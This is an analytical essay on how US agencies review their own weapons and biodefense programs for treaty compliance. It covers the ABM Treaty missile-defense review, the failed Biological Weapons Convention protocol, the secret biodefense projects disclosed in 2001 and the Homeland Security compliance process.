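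The 2025 edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* has 51 pages. Four of them concern the United States, which the department found in compliance with all its obligations. The passage on biological weapons gives the finding in one sentence and otherwise covers transparency and help to other countries. The department adds that when other states formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States reviewed the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance." The report does not list the concerns or describe any correction, though classified annexes may contain more.

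The department examines other countries more closely. It distinguishes violations from "compliance concerns", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. For example, it found no evidence that Burma had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but remained concerned about secrecy surrounding Burma's past nuclear work. It recorded no compliance concerns of this kind about the United States.

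The American pages contain one substantial legal argument. In 2023 the United States stopped giving Russia inspection access, missile test data and various notifications under the New START nuclear treaty. The department defends these steps as lawful countermeasures to Russian violations, reversible if Russia returned to compliance. International law allows countermeasures, so the argument is respectable, but it comes from a party to the dispute.

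Who writes the report helps explain the difference. The 1999 law makes the verification official responsible for the parts on other countries and does not mention the part on American conduct. If the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must submit a substitute report by June 15, but under the U.S. Code that report covers only "the adherence of other nations."

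Outside critics have also concentrated on the sections about other countries. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2012) found the 2012 edition too ambiguous about other states. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that the 2020 edition accused others on little evidence while the United States was abandoning agreements.

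The duty to report remained in the U.S. Code in April 2026, but there is no sign of a public edition for that year. Lateness alone would not be unusual, since the 2012 edition appeared in August and in 2020 the department met the deadline with only an executive summary. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020) reviewed that summary in April 2020.

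### Deadlock over the biological weapons protocol

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to some of them, and allowed investigations of suspicious sites. President Clinton called for an international inspection system in his 1998 State of the Union address.

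The departments of the Clinton administration could not agree on the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Barbara Rosenberg's article *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, based on her congressional testimony of June 2001, described "virtual deadlock in the inter-agency process" throughout six years of talks. Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists and favored the protocol, blamed unnamed agencies for protecting their own turf. By most accounts, the Defense Department resisted declarations that might expose its biodefense work, and the Commerce Department raised the drug industry's concerns about its trade secrets.

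This kind of process favors a department that opposes a treaty. American negotiators need an agreed position before they can propose anything, so a department can block a proposal by withholding its agreement. An arms control office that wants a treaty has to persuade all the other departments, or get the White House to overrule any that object. In this case Britain took the lead on compliance measures, and Rosenberg thought the protocol would have been much stronger if the Western governments had supported Britain's original proposals.

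The United States objected to the rules on which biodefense facilities states would have to declare and, from 2001, questioned whether they should declare private production plants at all. The chairman of the talks made large concessions in his compromise text, which exempted biodefense facilities below a certain size and those not doing specified kinds of work. Most drug plants would have little to declare and would receive no visits. Inspectors would have to give two weeks' notice of a visit, and the host government would decide what they could do on site.

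President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and ordered a review of the protocol. The reviewers reportedly rejected the text because it was too weak to catch violators, endangered military and commercial secrets, and threatened the Australia Group, an arrangement among governments to control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Rosenberg replied that Washington had insisted on most of the weaknesses. She also thought that in calling the protocol too weak to catch violators, the reviewers misunderstood it, since it could not have detected violations with high confidence but might have deterred them.

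Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, explained how random visits could help expose a hidden weapons program. A government with such a program would prefer to hide it in a legitimate laboratory. Random visits make that risky, so the government has to move the program to an undeclared site. It must then also hide all the equipment there that it should have declared, and finding that equipment would reveal a violation even if nobody found a weapon.

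On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no changes to it would help. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference was suspended for a year. Negotiators never returned to the protocol. In November 2026, Prior (2026) wrote in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still had no independent inspection body. DiNanno told the Senate in March that the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation was working toward the AI verification system President Trump had proposed for the convention, which DiNanno hoped to see in the "very near term".

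The deadlock does not fully explain the result. Bush's officials might have rejected a stronger text as readily as a weak one. Some of the departments' worries were also reasonable, since a visiting inspector could learn something useful about a country's defenses. But the delay took up the years when a president was publicly in favor. Rosenberg described deadlock both in the first four years of the talks, when ACDA was a separate agency, and in the last two, when it was part of the State Department.

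### Independence or closeness to power

An independent director can take a disagreement to the president, as Foster did over the NATO fleet. An assistant secretary has to convince an under secretary and then the secretary of state, who may have good diplomatic reasons to give way. For instance, the Biden administration removed three Indian nuclear entities from an export control list in its last days, although India had not offered them for international inspection. Schwartz and Wier think that this damaged nonproliferation standards, and that the State Department's regional officials often overlook such effects.

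Their remedy, however, is a more powerful under secretary inside the department. Presidents of both parties have given important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes ignored T's specialists. In fiscal year 2024 the under secretary's own office was the smallest of any under secretary's, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger. Based on 2024 staffing, the 2025 reorganization roughly doubled the number of people under T, and DiNanno puts the combined annual budget at $9.1 billion. An official who controls military aid and police training has something to offer foreign governments and colleagues.

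The history of the chemical weapons treaty supports the case for closeness. Rosenberg credited President George H. W. Bush's determination with overcoming the departments' narrow interests and getting the Chemical Weapons Convention finished, while the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention had no such sponsor. John Wolf, a former assistant secretary for nonproliferation, made a similar point in 2005, saying that who was in charge mattered more than how the bureaucracy was organized.

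But the official in charge of arms control may not want the treaty. DiNanno told the senators that he had promised to reassess participation in "any agreement that constrains the United States or our interests." The successes he listed for the merged bureau included nuclear cooperation agreements, more visa denials and over 100 diplomatic requests to stop suspect shipments. None of them involved checking an American program. An under secretary with those priorities may have great influence in Washington but be unlikely to use it against the Pentagon.

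Being close to a willing president therefore seems to help an arms control agency most in concluding a treaty. Independence should matter more when the agency polices its own government, but there is little evidence for this. It is hard to find a public case in which either ACDA or the State Department stopped an American weapons program on treaty grounds, partly because the Pentagon's own reviewers see those programs first.

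## How the Pentagon reviews weapons programs against treaties

In July 1992 the Department of Defense adopted a general procedure for all arms control treaties, replacing a 1973 directive on nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. The current version, Directive 2060.01, dates from June 2020. It appears not to have been amended since, and the Department of the Air Force still cited it as its authority in March 2026.

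### From treaty manager to certification

The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, who mainly oversees the purchase and upkeep of weapons, runs the process. Under the Department of Defense directive, this official designates a *treaty manager* for an arms control agreement. The treaty manager chairs an implementation working group, which coordinates the work of carrying out the agreement, and a compliance review group. The review group's regular members come from the offices of the under secretary for policy, the general counsel and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The research, budget and cost-analysis offices send representatives on request, and a military service whose activities are affected sends someone to present its case.

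A case normally begins when a service seeks clearance. If somebody has already identified an activity as doubtful, the service must get approval before starting it, which makes the procedure a *red-light review*. Other activities go ahead unless someone stops them, which is closer to a *green-light review*. The under secretary can also order a review that nobody requested, and a service must submit for review any problems that come up in other ways, such as during a foreign inspection.

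The chair's recommendation must now include any separate views from within the department, along with the written rationale. The 1992 directive called only for a "coordinated rationale" and did not mention dissent, so an office that disagreed with the recommendation could not be sure the under secretary would hear its objection. The current directive does not set a deadline for the under secretary's certification or require anyone to publish it.

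### The reviewers' position

The official who certifies a weapon is therefore also responsible for getting weapons built, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But the arrangement has an advantage, because the head of acquisition can order a program to change its design, while a lawyer in another office can only object.

The same conflict exists in an office under this official that manages all the chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional treaties. According to the Department of Defense's *Threat Reduction and Arms Control*, the office also funds research on defeating other countries' weapons of mass destruction, and part of its mission is to strengthen nonproliferation agreements "to increase lethality and protect the Homeland." It belongs to a larger organization that covers nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defense, so its treaty staff are close colleagues of people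 whose programs they may have to question.

The State Department has no seat in the review group, though it would have to defend the group's decision to foreign governments. Keeping the group small protects secrets and probably saves time. But State may not hear about a doubtful program unless the Pentagon brings it up, because the under secretary for policy speaks for the Pentagon in its dealings with other departments. The nearest substitute for State in the group is the policy office, which must identify activities that might lead other treaty parties to question American compliance.

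The 1992 directive did not mention special access programs, which now have their own procedure for compliance questions. A service with a question about such a program contacts the director of the relevant special access office and the chairman of a senior review group for these programs. The chairman then coordinates with the ordinary compliance review group. The ordinary reviewers should therefore still learn of the case, but they depend on the chairman to bring it to them, and the current directive does not specify how much of the file they may see.

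### Compliance officers in the services

Each service must name a compliance manager in writing for each treaty. In the Air Force, this is the deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence and nuclear integration. Under Department of Defense rules, the Navy's compliance manager is the assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition, so the conflict of interest at the top of the Pentagon recurs one level down. The assistant secretary relies on the director of Strategic Systems Programs, which is responsible for the Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The director chairs a Naval Arms Control Review Board, which examines proposed weapons before the first major decision on their development.

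The Navy relies partly on program managers to raise doubts about treaty compliance, but the director's staff must also look for the programs and research most likely to conflict with a treaty and work with their managers on the designs. The director or a senior representative also joins discussions of arms control questions about the Navy's special access programs. The Army put its policies into a single regulation, the Department of the Army's *Army Arms Control Implementation Policy* (2010).

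At an Air Force base, the treaty compliance officer reports directly to the commander on treaty matters. Commands may not move or reclassify the service's dedicated arms control positions unless its policy division in Washington agrees. These rules are useful protections for a fairly junior official. But the service doesn't have enough full-time officers for every base that may need one, and a Department of the Air Force instruction lets a regional officer cover several bases.

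Much of these officers' work is on inspections and has little to do with judging new weapons. For example, if foreign inspectors demand access to an Air Force site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a specialist team must deploy there within 12 hours of formal notice to help the United States show that it is complying while protecting the site's other secrets. An officer can be very good at this work without ever having questioned a weapons program.

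### A missile defense at sea

The 1990s dispute over missile defense is the best-documented test of the Pentagon's review process. Officials badly wanted the weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was unclear, and enough of the reasoning became public to compare two programs.

The ABM Treaty banned sea-based defenses against strategic, or long-range, missiles. It did not limit theater defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. But Article VI forbade the parties to give other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test them "in an ABM mode", and the treaty defined neither phrase.

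The line between theater and strategic missiles had also moved. In 1972 the two governments counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers as strategic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. By the 1990s China had a theater missile that could fly 3,500 kilometers. A defense that could stop it might therefore count as an ABM system under the 1972 standard.

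Pentagon reviewers had criteria for what counted as testing in an ABM mode, which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on in 1978 and kept classified. The United States also used the "Foster Box", named after John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief in 1972. Under it, tests against a target moving faster than two kilometers a second, or at an altitude above 40 kilometers, got a further review. Exceeding these figures did not make a test unlawful.

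After Iraq fired Scud missiles at American troops and Israeli cities in 1991, the Pentagon gave theater defense much more attention. The Army was developing Theater High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD, a land-based interceptor with a transportable radar. The Navy wanted Upper Tier, later renamed Navy Theater Wide, which would fire interceptors from cruisers and destroyers. THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometers a second, while the Navy's two candidate designs would have reached between 4 and 4.8 kilometers a second.

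The compliance review group used computer simulations to judge what missile interceptors could do. *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*, a 1996 task force report, describes simulations that pitted one interceptor against one strategic missile. The task force thought this exaggerated the interceptors' abilities, since a real attack would be much harder to stop.

On April 12, 1995, the Defense Department told Congress that the Navy's Upper Tier system "does not have capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and that the ABM Treaty would permit its deployment. The department reached this finding despite the interceptor's speed. *SMDC History* (Lang, 2018), an account by an Army command historian, notes that the finding was conditional on the Navy not testing the system in an ABM mode.

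THAAD was slower but received a narrower approval. By 1996 the Pentagon had certified it only through the demonstration and validation phase, leaving open whether the Army could ever deploy it. The published accounts do not explain the difference. The Navy's plan may have contained stricter limits, or the reviewers may have been more generous because the Navy's program was less mature.

### What the review changed

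The clearest effect was on the information the interceptors could use. The Navy's approved plan relied on the firing ship's own radar, so the ship had to be near the enemy's launch site and hit the missile while it was still climbing. With tracking data from satellites, the same interceptor could have attacked missiles later in flight. The task force expected the Pentagon to make a similar restriction a condition for deploying THAAD. It calculated that outside data would almost double the area THAAD could defend against a missile fired from 1,000 kilometers away.

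The evidence of delay is weaker. The task force warned that compliance problems might seriously set back interceptors faster than three kilometers a second, but this was a prediction. In 1997 the United States announced that it had no plans to test a fast theater interceptor against a ballistic missile before April 1999, but there is no indication that the Navy would have been ready sooner.

Treaty limits may also have constrained designs without the review group ever seeing it. The task force argued that a figure meant only to trigger a review can become a ceiling, because program managers stay below it to avoid trouble. Critics in Congress similarly feared that the Pentagon would "dumb down" its designs to avoid long arguments with Russia. But neither the task force nor the critics named an engineer who had cut an interceptor's speed for this reason.

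Other evidence suggests that the lawyers interpreted the treaty to allow what the services already wanted. Russia proposed a speed limit of three kilometers a second for theater interceptors. The United States rejected it for the system as a whole in 1994 because it would have ruled out both Navy designs but not THAAD. The finding in the Navy's favor came the following spring, while the talks were stalled. In 1997 the two governments signed agreements that automatically cleared slower interceptors, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than five kilometers a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometers. Faster interceptors had to observe the same limits on targets, but each country would judge for itself whether they complied with the treaty.

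The United States also declared that it had no plans for sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5 kilometers a second. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Navy's design would fly just below that speed. The limit looks very much as if it was chosen to fit the Navy's existing design. The Clinton administration insisted that the agreements would not impede any American theater defense, and that all six of its main programs could continue.

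Most of the task force wanted freer development of missile defenses, so they had reason to overstate the treaty's burden. The administration needed Senate approval for the agreements, so it had reason to understate their effects. The limit on outside data is the strongest evidence that the treaty constrained missile defenses, because it was a specific restriction with a measurable disadvantage. Even that disadvantage was partly hypothetical in 1996, since the Pentagon had not yet deployed the tracking satellites that would have supplied the data.

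### Whether the reading was convenient

Using simulations held American weapons to a stricter standard than the United States could apply to Russia's. The United States could watch a Russian test by satellite but could not see what a Russian computer predicted about an untested weapon. The task force called this a double standard and wanted the Pentagon to consider only what a system had demonstrated in tests. The use of the stricter standard suggests that reviewers were not looking for excuses to approve weapons.

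The approval of Upper Tier is harder to defend because it relied partly on how the Navy planned to use the weapon, and the Navy could change its plans without Russia noticing. During the treaty negotiations, the Americans were the ones worried about hidden abilities, and they wanted to stop the Soviet Union from upgrading its anti-aircraft missiles. *Twixt Scilla and Charybdis* (Faggioli 1996), an Army colonel's defense of the theater programs, reports that one Soviet negotiator joked that even an automatic rifle might occasionally bring down an airplane.

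In the 1990s President Clinton dropped the broad reading of the ABM Treaty that the Reagan administration had adopted in 1985, but he proposed that theater defenses be judged only by their demonstrated ability against strategic missiles. Russia objected that an untested system could still be dangerous. Gronlund and other arms control specialists thought American systems tested under Clinton's standard would "undermine the core of what the ABM Treaty was designed to prohibit." Faggioli replied that any ability against strategic missiles would be marginal and theoretical, and that the treaty's drafters never meant to prevent theater defense.

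His reply is reasonable for THAAD in the form the Pentagon had approved, but less convincing for a fleet of much faster interceptors. The United States would probably not have accepted Russian ships with such weapons near its coast on a promise that their crews would use only the ships' own radars. By that test, the Navy's approval was convenient, although the method of review was not.

The Pentagon was more open about its plans for a national missile defense (NMD) of American territory. At a hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *National Missile Defense and the ABM Treaty* (1997), the chairman, Senator Thad Cochran, read from the Pentagon's request for bids: "Treaty compliance of the deployed NMD system is not a requirement." The administration had promised to keep the development work lawful and, if necessary, to seek a treaty amendment before deployment. John Holum, director of the Arms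 Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that the review group would wait for a specific design and that the Defense Department had the lead on compliance. Waiting made sense because nobody can review an undefined system, but it also meant that the lawyers would reach their conclusion after the engineers had made many of the important choices.

### The Aegis test and withdrawal

The George W. Bush administration developed its missile defense program without regard to the treaty's limits. *Missile Defense* (Hildreth and Woolf 2002) describes three activities that the compliance review group examined in 2001: building a test site in Alaska, running a Patriot test that involved several radars, and using a ship's Aegis radar to track a long-range target during an interception. The group sent its preliminary findings to Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, and reportedly concluded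 that the Aegis tracking would violate the treaty.

In late October Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that treaty concerns had delayed the test. Observers then cited information that the missile defense organization had postponed it for technical reasons. Rumsfeld agreed, but said the treaty would still have forced the Pentagon to drop the Aegis part. So the review apparently removed one part of the test, but it did not cause the delay that Rumsfeld first attributed to it.

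Bush wanted to be rid of the treaty, and a finding that it blocked a useful test strengthened his case. Some observers suspected that Rumsfeld had publicized the problem for that reason. The reviewers may have been entirely honest, but they would have risked little by reporting a conflict that helped the president, so the episode does not prove that they could refuse a determined leadership.

On December 13, 2001, Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He wanted a defense of the whole national territory, which the treaty's first article banned. Any lawyer would have found that extremely difficult to approve, whereas the department had already found a way to approve Upper Tier. Those who believe that the review constrained the Pentagon can cite the government's decision to withdraw rather than ask its lawyers for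 another generous interpretation. That decision shows that the treaty's plainest prohibition still mattered in 2001, but it is poor evidence about how strictly the review group handled the ambiguous ones.

It does support the realists on one point, since the legal limits lasted only until a president decided they were too burdensome. But withdrawal at least had to be public. If the Pentagon had quietly adopted a looser reading of the treaty, Russia might have learned of it only years later, after the weapons had been deployed at sea.

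The Navy eventually used the freedom that withdrawal gave it. In November 2020, a destroyer in the Pacific used tracking data from sensors beyond the ship to shoot down a target representing an intercontinental missile. The Pentagon's reviewers had assumed in 1995 that the Navy would not attempt this kind of interception. The test does not prove their finding wrong, because the interceptor was a later, larger version of the one they had reviewed.

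## Reviewing secret biodefense research

In biodefense, work with the same germ in the same laboratory can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Reviewers therefore have much less to measure than when they judge a missile interceptor, where they can start from its speed and range.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans germs and toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict." A reviewer therefore has to ask what a project is for and whether that purpose requires this particular germ in this quantity. A laboratory testing a vaccine may need a small sample but would struggle to explain a large stock. The treaty sets no numerical limits. According to *Chemical and biological weapon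 developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), compliance depends largely on a judgment of intent, and perceptions of the enemy inevitably affect that judgment.

The hardest cases involve threat assessment, which is research into what an enemy's weapon could do. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, traces the reasoning behind it to a committee of American scientists in 1942, who thought preparing a defense "necessitates a knowledge of the offense." They had little intelligence about Germany and Japan, so they assumed the enemy was doing whatever was technically feasible. Germany did not have the program they feared, and by the end of the war the American and British programs were far more sophisticated than either enemy's. A sincere wish to defend the country can evidently justify a good deal of work on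 weapons.

### Three projects disclosed in 2001

On September 4, 2001, the New York Times report *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed three secret American projects. Two dated from the Clinton administration, and the third was about to begin.

The CIA started Clear Vision in 1997 to learn how a small Soviet germ bomb would perform. It tried to find or buy one, failed, and decided to build a replica. The agency's lawyers approved the plan because the intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it was under way, and some of President Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer then led an assessment by several departments, which concluded that the project did not violate the treaty, and the work continued. A contractor tested the replica with harmless substitutes for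 germs.

After the tests ended in 2000, officials debated the question again and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA argued that the device lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon. The agency ended the project around the close of Clinton's term but continued to insist that it could legally run such tests. Zanders and colleagues report that the agency did not seek more money once the project became controversial. They add that the project failed to meet one of the CIA's own conditions, credible intelligence that an adversary was developing or deploying the weapon. The legal doubts may therefore have helped to prevent further work, but they did not stop the original tests.

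The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Bacchus. Its experts assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment, partly to see whether the purchases would form a pattern that could reveal a real weapons program. They found no such pattern and produced only harmless substitutes for weapons agents. According to Zanders and colleagues, CIA legal reviews found the factory lawful because its purpose was defensive and nobody intended to make a real weapons agent. It is unclear why CIA lawyers would have judged a Pentagon project. Neither their account nor the Times's mentions the Pentagon's compliance review group, although the department had had a general procedure for treaty questions since 1992. Former officials told the Times that the Pentagon never reported the factory to the White House.

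The third project was a plan to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a 1997 article. The strain resisted Russia's vaccine, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it would also defeat the different vaccine given to American soldiers. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but never sent one. The CIA drew up plans to make the strain, then hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn the strain into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, took over the project. Pentagon lawyers found that the project complied with the treaty, and the department approved it that October.

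The CIA's hesitation delayed the anthrax work only until another agency that saw the evidence differently took it over. No office was in a position to notice this. Former officials said Clinton was never briefed on any of the projects, and one conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking them against the country's arms control pledges. Some officials also thought the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run three such projects at once, which suggests that the American reading of Article I was a convenient one.

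The Pentagon disagreed. Its spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said on the day of the disclosure that the United States had complied with the convention in all instances, according to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001).

Critics replied that the lawyers had misread the treaty. Barbara Rosenberg, the supporter of the failed inspection protocol, made the most detailed case in *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg 2003). She pointed out that the exemption for protective purposes appears in the part of Article I on germs and toxins, not in the part on weapons and means of delivery. She also argued that "designed to use" cannot mean "intended to use", because the drafters wanted to get rid of the weapons themselves. A state under pressure in a war might use whatever it had, including devices it had built for research. Rosenberg could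 cite the commander of the Army's main biodefense laboratory, who had told the Senate in 1989 that addressing weapons delivery systems was clearly prohibited.

Her reading fits the structure of the article better than the CIA's. The lawyers still had an arguable case for Clear Vision, because the phrase "for hostile purposes" also appears in the ban on weapons, and a device that cannot work may not be a weapon. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal." He thought such experiments could be justified, depending on the specifics, but he also thought scientists and the public should be able to scrutinize them.

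Parties to the BWC are supposed to exchange information about their biodefense work every year. The United States had filed unusually detailed declarations but had left out Clear Vision and Bacchus. The anthrax plan was too recent to appear. Rosenberg suspected that officials had conveniently assumed the exchange covered only the Pentagon's official biodefense program. She also reported, citing one unnamed source, that a Pentagon project in the late 1990s had made hundreds of bomblets at an Army site in Maryland. She knew of no record that anyone had questioned its legality. If the source was right, Clear Vision received more scrutiny than the Maryland project.

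Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that foreign governments said little in public. The September 11 attacks came a week after the disclosure, and according to Rosenberg, American allies said privately that they had kept quiet out of sympathy.

### How five governments check themselves

In February 2008, officials from Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States met outside experts in Washington to compare how they ensured that their biodefense research complied with the treaty. *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009), a report by CISSM, the University of Maryland center that helped organize the meeting, describes each country's system. It sorts most of them into green-light review, where work starts unless someone stops it, and red-light review, where work can't start until it is approved.

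| Program | Annual spending | Who checks the work against the treaty | Can work start without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, defense science agency | A$2.65 million | Advisory committee from four departments, with one academic | Yes |
| Canada, defense research agency | C$7.1–9 million | Three outside experts, who audit the program | Yes |
| Germany, armed forces | €11.4 million | No treaty reviewer; budget, scientific and safety checks | Not before a budget review |
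| Britain, Ministry of Defence | £55.4 million | The scientists, with advisers on request | Yes |
| United States, Pentagon | $913 million | Each service, with a review group for disputed cases | Usually |
| United States, Homeland Security | $136 million | A compliance office and a group of senior officials | Rarely |

The spending figures are for 2007, except Canada's, which is for 2006.

Germany's armed forces avoid much of the problem by doing no classified biodefense research. They run only 15 to 20 projects a year and publish the topics, goals and content of all their medical research. Foreign scientists sit on the council that reviews proposals, and state authorities inspect the laboratories under ordinary laws on genetic engineering and infection. A project like Clear Vision would be hard to run in this system because too many people would see it, even though none of these checks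 is a legal review under the BWC.

Canada lets outsiders review its classified biodefense research. Its Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee grew out of a 1988 review that called for an "arms-length mechanism" to ensure that research remained defensive. The committee's three members come from outside the government and hold security clearances. Every year they receive a briefing on each project, including the secret ones, visit laboratories, examine records and, if they wish, talk to staff away from the site. They then publish a report on the unclassified work. They cannot veto a project, and the foreign ministry leads the formal compliance review, but they are harder to mislead than a committee that sees only what a sponsor chooses to submit.

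Australia's committee includes the foreign affairs, health and attorney general's departments as well as defense. It meets once a year to look at proposed and continuing projects. It can only advise, but a concern from any member can lead to a formal review between departments. This suits a program of about 30 people, which is small enough for a committee to go through its work in one meeting.

Britain had the largest biodefense program outside the United States and one of the least formal review systems. A scientist at Porton Down, the government's defense laboratory, who was unsure about a project would ask the laboratory's own arms control adviser. Questions could go on to the Ministry of Defence's policy staff and lawyers or to the Foreign Office, but they rarely did. Scientists had asked for written guidelines, and the ministry had been working on them for several years. Even under the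 new guidelines, individual scientists would have to recognize that a project needed review and ask for it, which is a lot to expect of people who may have spent months planning an experiment and believe in its purpose.

The Pentagon's system differed from Britain's mainly in its paperwork. Each service reported all its biological work to the treaty manager once a year and explained why each activity was lawful. The treaty manager checked the reports and passed the results to the compliance review group, which met only when someone raised a question. Filing a report did not mean getting approval, and the services had no common criteria for compliance. The annual reports could expose a doubtful project, but often only after it had begun.

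### The Homeland Security process

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the 2001 attacks, had particular reason to be careful because it was building a biodefense center at Fort Detrick, the Army base in Maryland that once housed the American germ weapons program. Okutani recounts that a 2004 presentation listed work there on modifying and dispersing dangerous germs, and that the department originally planned to classify all of it. Several specialists questioned whether this would comply with the treaty, and others worried that foreign governments would copy it. An August 2005 directive required the department to assess all relevant projects before funding them, and again whenever they changed significantly.

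As CISSM describes it, the review begins when the laboratory or contractor that will do the work fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the project's intent, materials and equipment. The laboratory or contractor also writes a summary explaining why the work is necessary and whether any specific intelligence supports it. Analysts in the department's compliance office check the documents against the treaty, American law and government policy. They may also object to a lawful project if it would look like a violation or seems too risky to be worth doing.

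The office then puts the project into one of three categories. Category 1 projects raise no concern. Category 2 covers work that might reasonably look like a treaty problem, for example because it would produce data on serious vulnerabilities. Category 3 includes every project involving one of seven kinds of experiment that a federal advisory board identified as open to misuse. It also includes most work with the germs and toxins the government regulates most strictly, and other projects whose quantities, equipment or procedures could raise questions about their purpose.

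All projects go to a compliance review group of senior officials. The deputy secretary or a designee chairs it, and the other regular members are the general counsel and the heads of policy and of science and technology. The group meets two or three times a year. Members receive the Category 1 summaries in a book beforehand and do not normally discuss them. The compliance officer briefs them on each Category 2 and Category 3 project, and for Category 3 the lead scientist or program manager must also appear. Every member must agree before a project can go ahead, and for Category 3 every member must sign. Only urgent Category 1 projects may start before the group has met. If members cannot agree, the chair sends a recommendation and any dissenting views to the secretary of homeland security.

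The compliance office was reviewing about 150 projects a year, and by February 2008, when the process was less than three years old, the group had not sent a single dispute to the secretary. Any member could have forced one by refusing to agree, so nobody had held out to the end, but we can't tell why from the lack of disputes alone. Sponsors may have fixed doubtful projects beforehand, or reviewers from the department that wanted the research may have seen little reason to object. The group could also have rejected projects unanimously without involving the secretary, so the absence of disputes is not evidence that it approved everything.

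Brandt Pasco, the lawyer who managed the compliance office, gave the Senate figures in testimony from around 2009, *The Role of the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate*. He reported that the group had by then approved 368 projects in Category 1, 18 in Category 2 and 22 in Category 3. About one approved project in ten had received closer attention. The testimony does not give the number of refusals, or of projects that sponsors changed or withdrew. The department keeps a database of written findings that could supply those numbers, but the public has only the totals.

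Pasco reported that the department twice ordered laboratories to stop work, and called this record conclusive proof of the program's value. One laboratory could no longer work with the most strictly regulated germs, and the other had to follow an improvement plan. But both orders enforced domestic regulations rather than the BWC. So they are evidence that the office would confront a contractor, but not that it would tell its own department that a project violated a treaty.

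The process lasted at least another decade. A DHS list of policies in force in November 2016 included the directive under a new number. In July 2019 the compliance office still covered the biological and chemical weapons treaties, along with seven other subjects ranging from animal care to foreign investment (O'Donnell, 2019, *DHS CAPO-Federal Select Agent Program Joint Inspection Overview*). Laboratories still needed its clearance before starting the department's projects on strictly regulated germs and toxins. It is unclear whether the group of senior officials still meets or must still decide unanimously.

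### Whether another agency should decide

Even under the Homeland Security process, the department that pays for the research makes the decision. The head of science and technology, whose directorate sponsors the projects, sits on the review group and set up the compliance office. Other departments, including State, give their views informally. Participants at the 2008 meeting were most divided over whether those departments should have a formal role.

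Many participants thought formal review by several agencies was unnecessary. They argued that agencies already looked at the technical side of each other's projects, and that an official who noticed a possible violation would speak up because compliance was part of the culture. They also thought formal review would cause unacceptable delays and demand too much of the reviewing agencies. Others answered that an agency has an inherent conflict of interest in judging its own projects, and that informal contacts had not always produced the scrutiny a project needed. They wanted a formal process only for the few projects close to what the treaty prohibits.

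The history of the three projects favors the second group. The White House learned of Clear Vision late and apparently never learned of Bacchus, so informal contacts had failed in at least two cases. As for cost, Pasco's office had 14 staff and a budget of about $2.8 million to oversee an $800 million research program. Outside agencies would need their own experts, but a review limited to difficult cases would be much smaller than Pasco's office. Delay is a stronger objection, since a group of senior officials that meets two or three times a year can keep a scientist waiting for months. In a disease emergency or after an attack, people could die because of the delay, so the process would need an emergency exception that sponsors could not easily abuse.

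A fixed rule would leave less to the reviewers' judgment. Participants considered a proposed ban on creating a new disease agent for threat assessment without credible evidence that some person or group had already made it. The ban might still have allowed the anthrax plan, because the Russian scientists had published their work. But civilian health agencies also create new strains in ordinary medical research, and the participants could not find wording that clearly allowed this. They also disagreed about whether the quantity of an agent would remain a useful sign of its purpose.

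The intelligence agencies had the most secret work and were the furthest behind in reviewing it. In 2008, seven years after the disclosure of Clear Vision, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was still designing a common review process for their classified biological research. One of the four principles for the process was that review should not "unduly impede or slow the research process." The deputy director of national intelligence would resolve complex cases, and the agencies could choose whether to consult the State Department.

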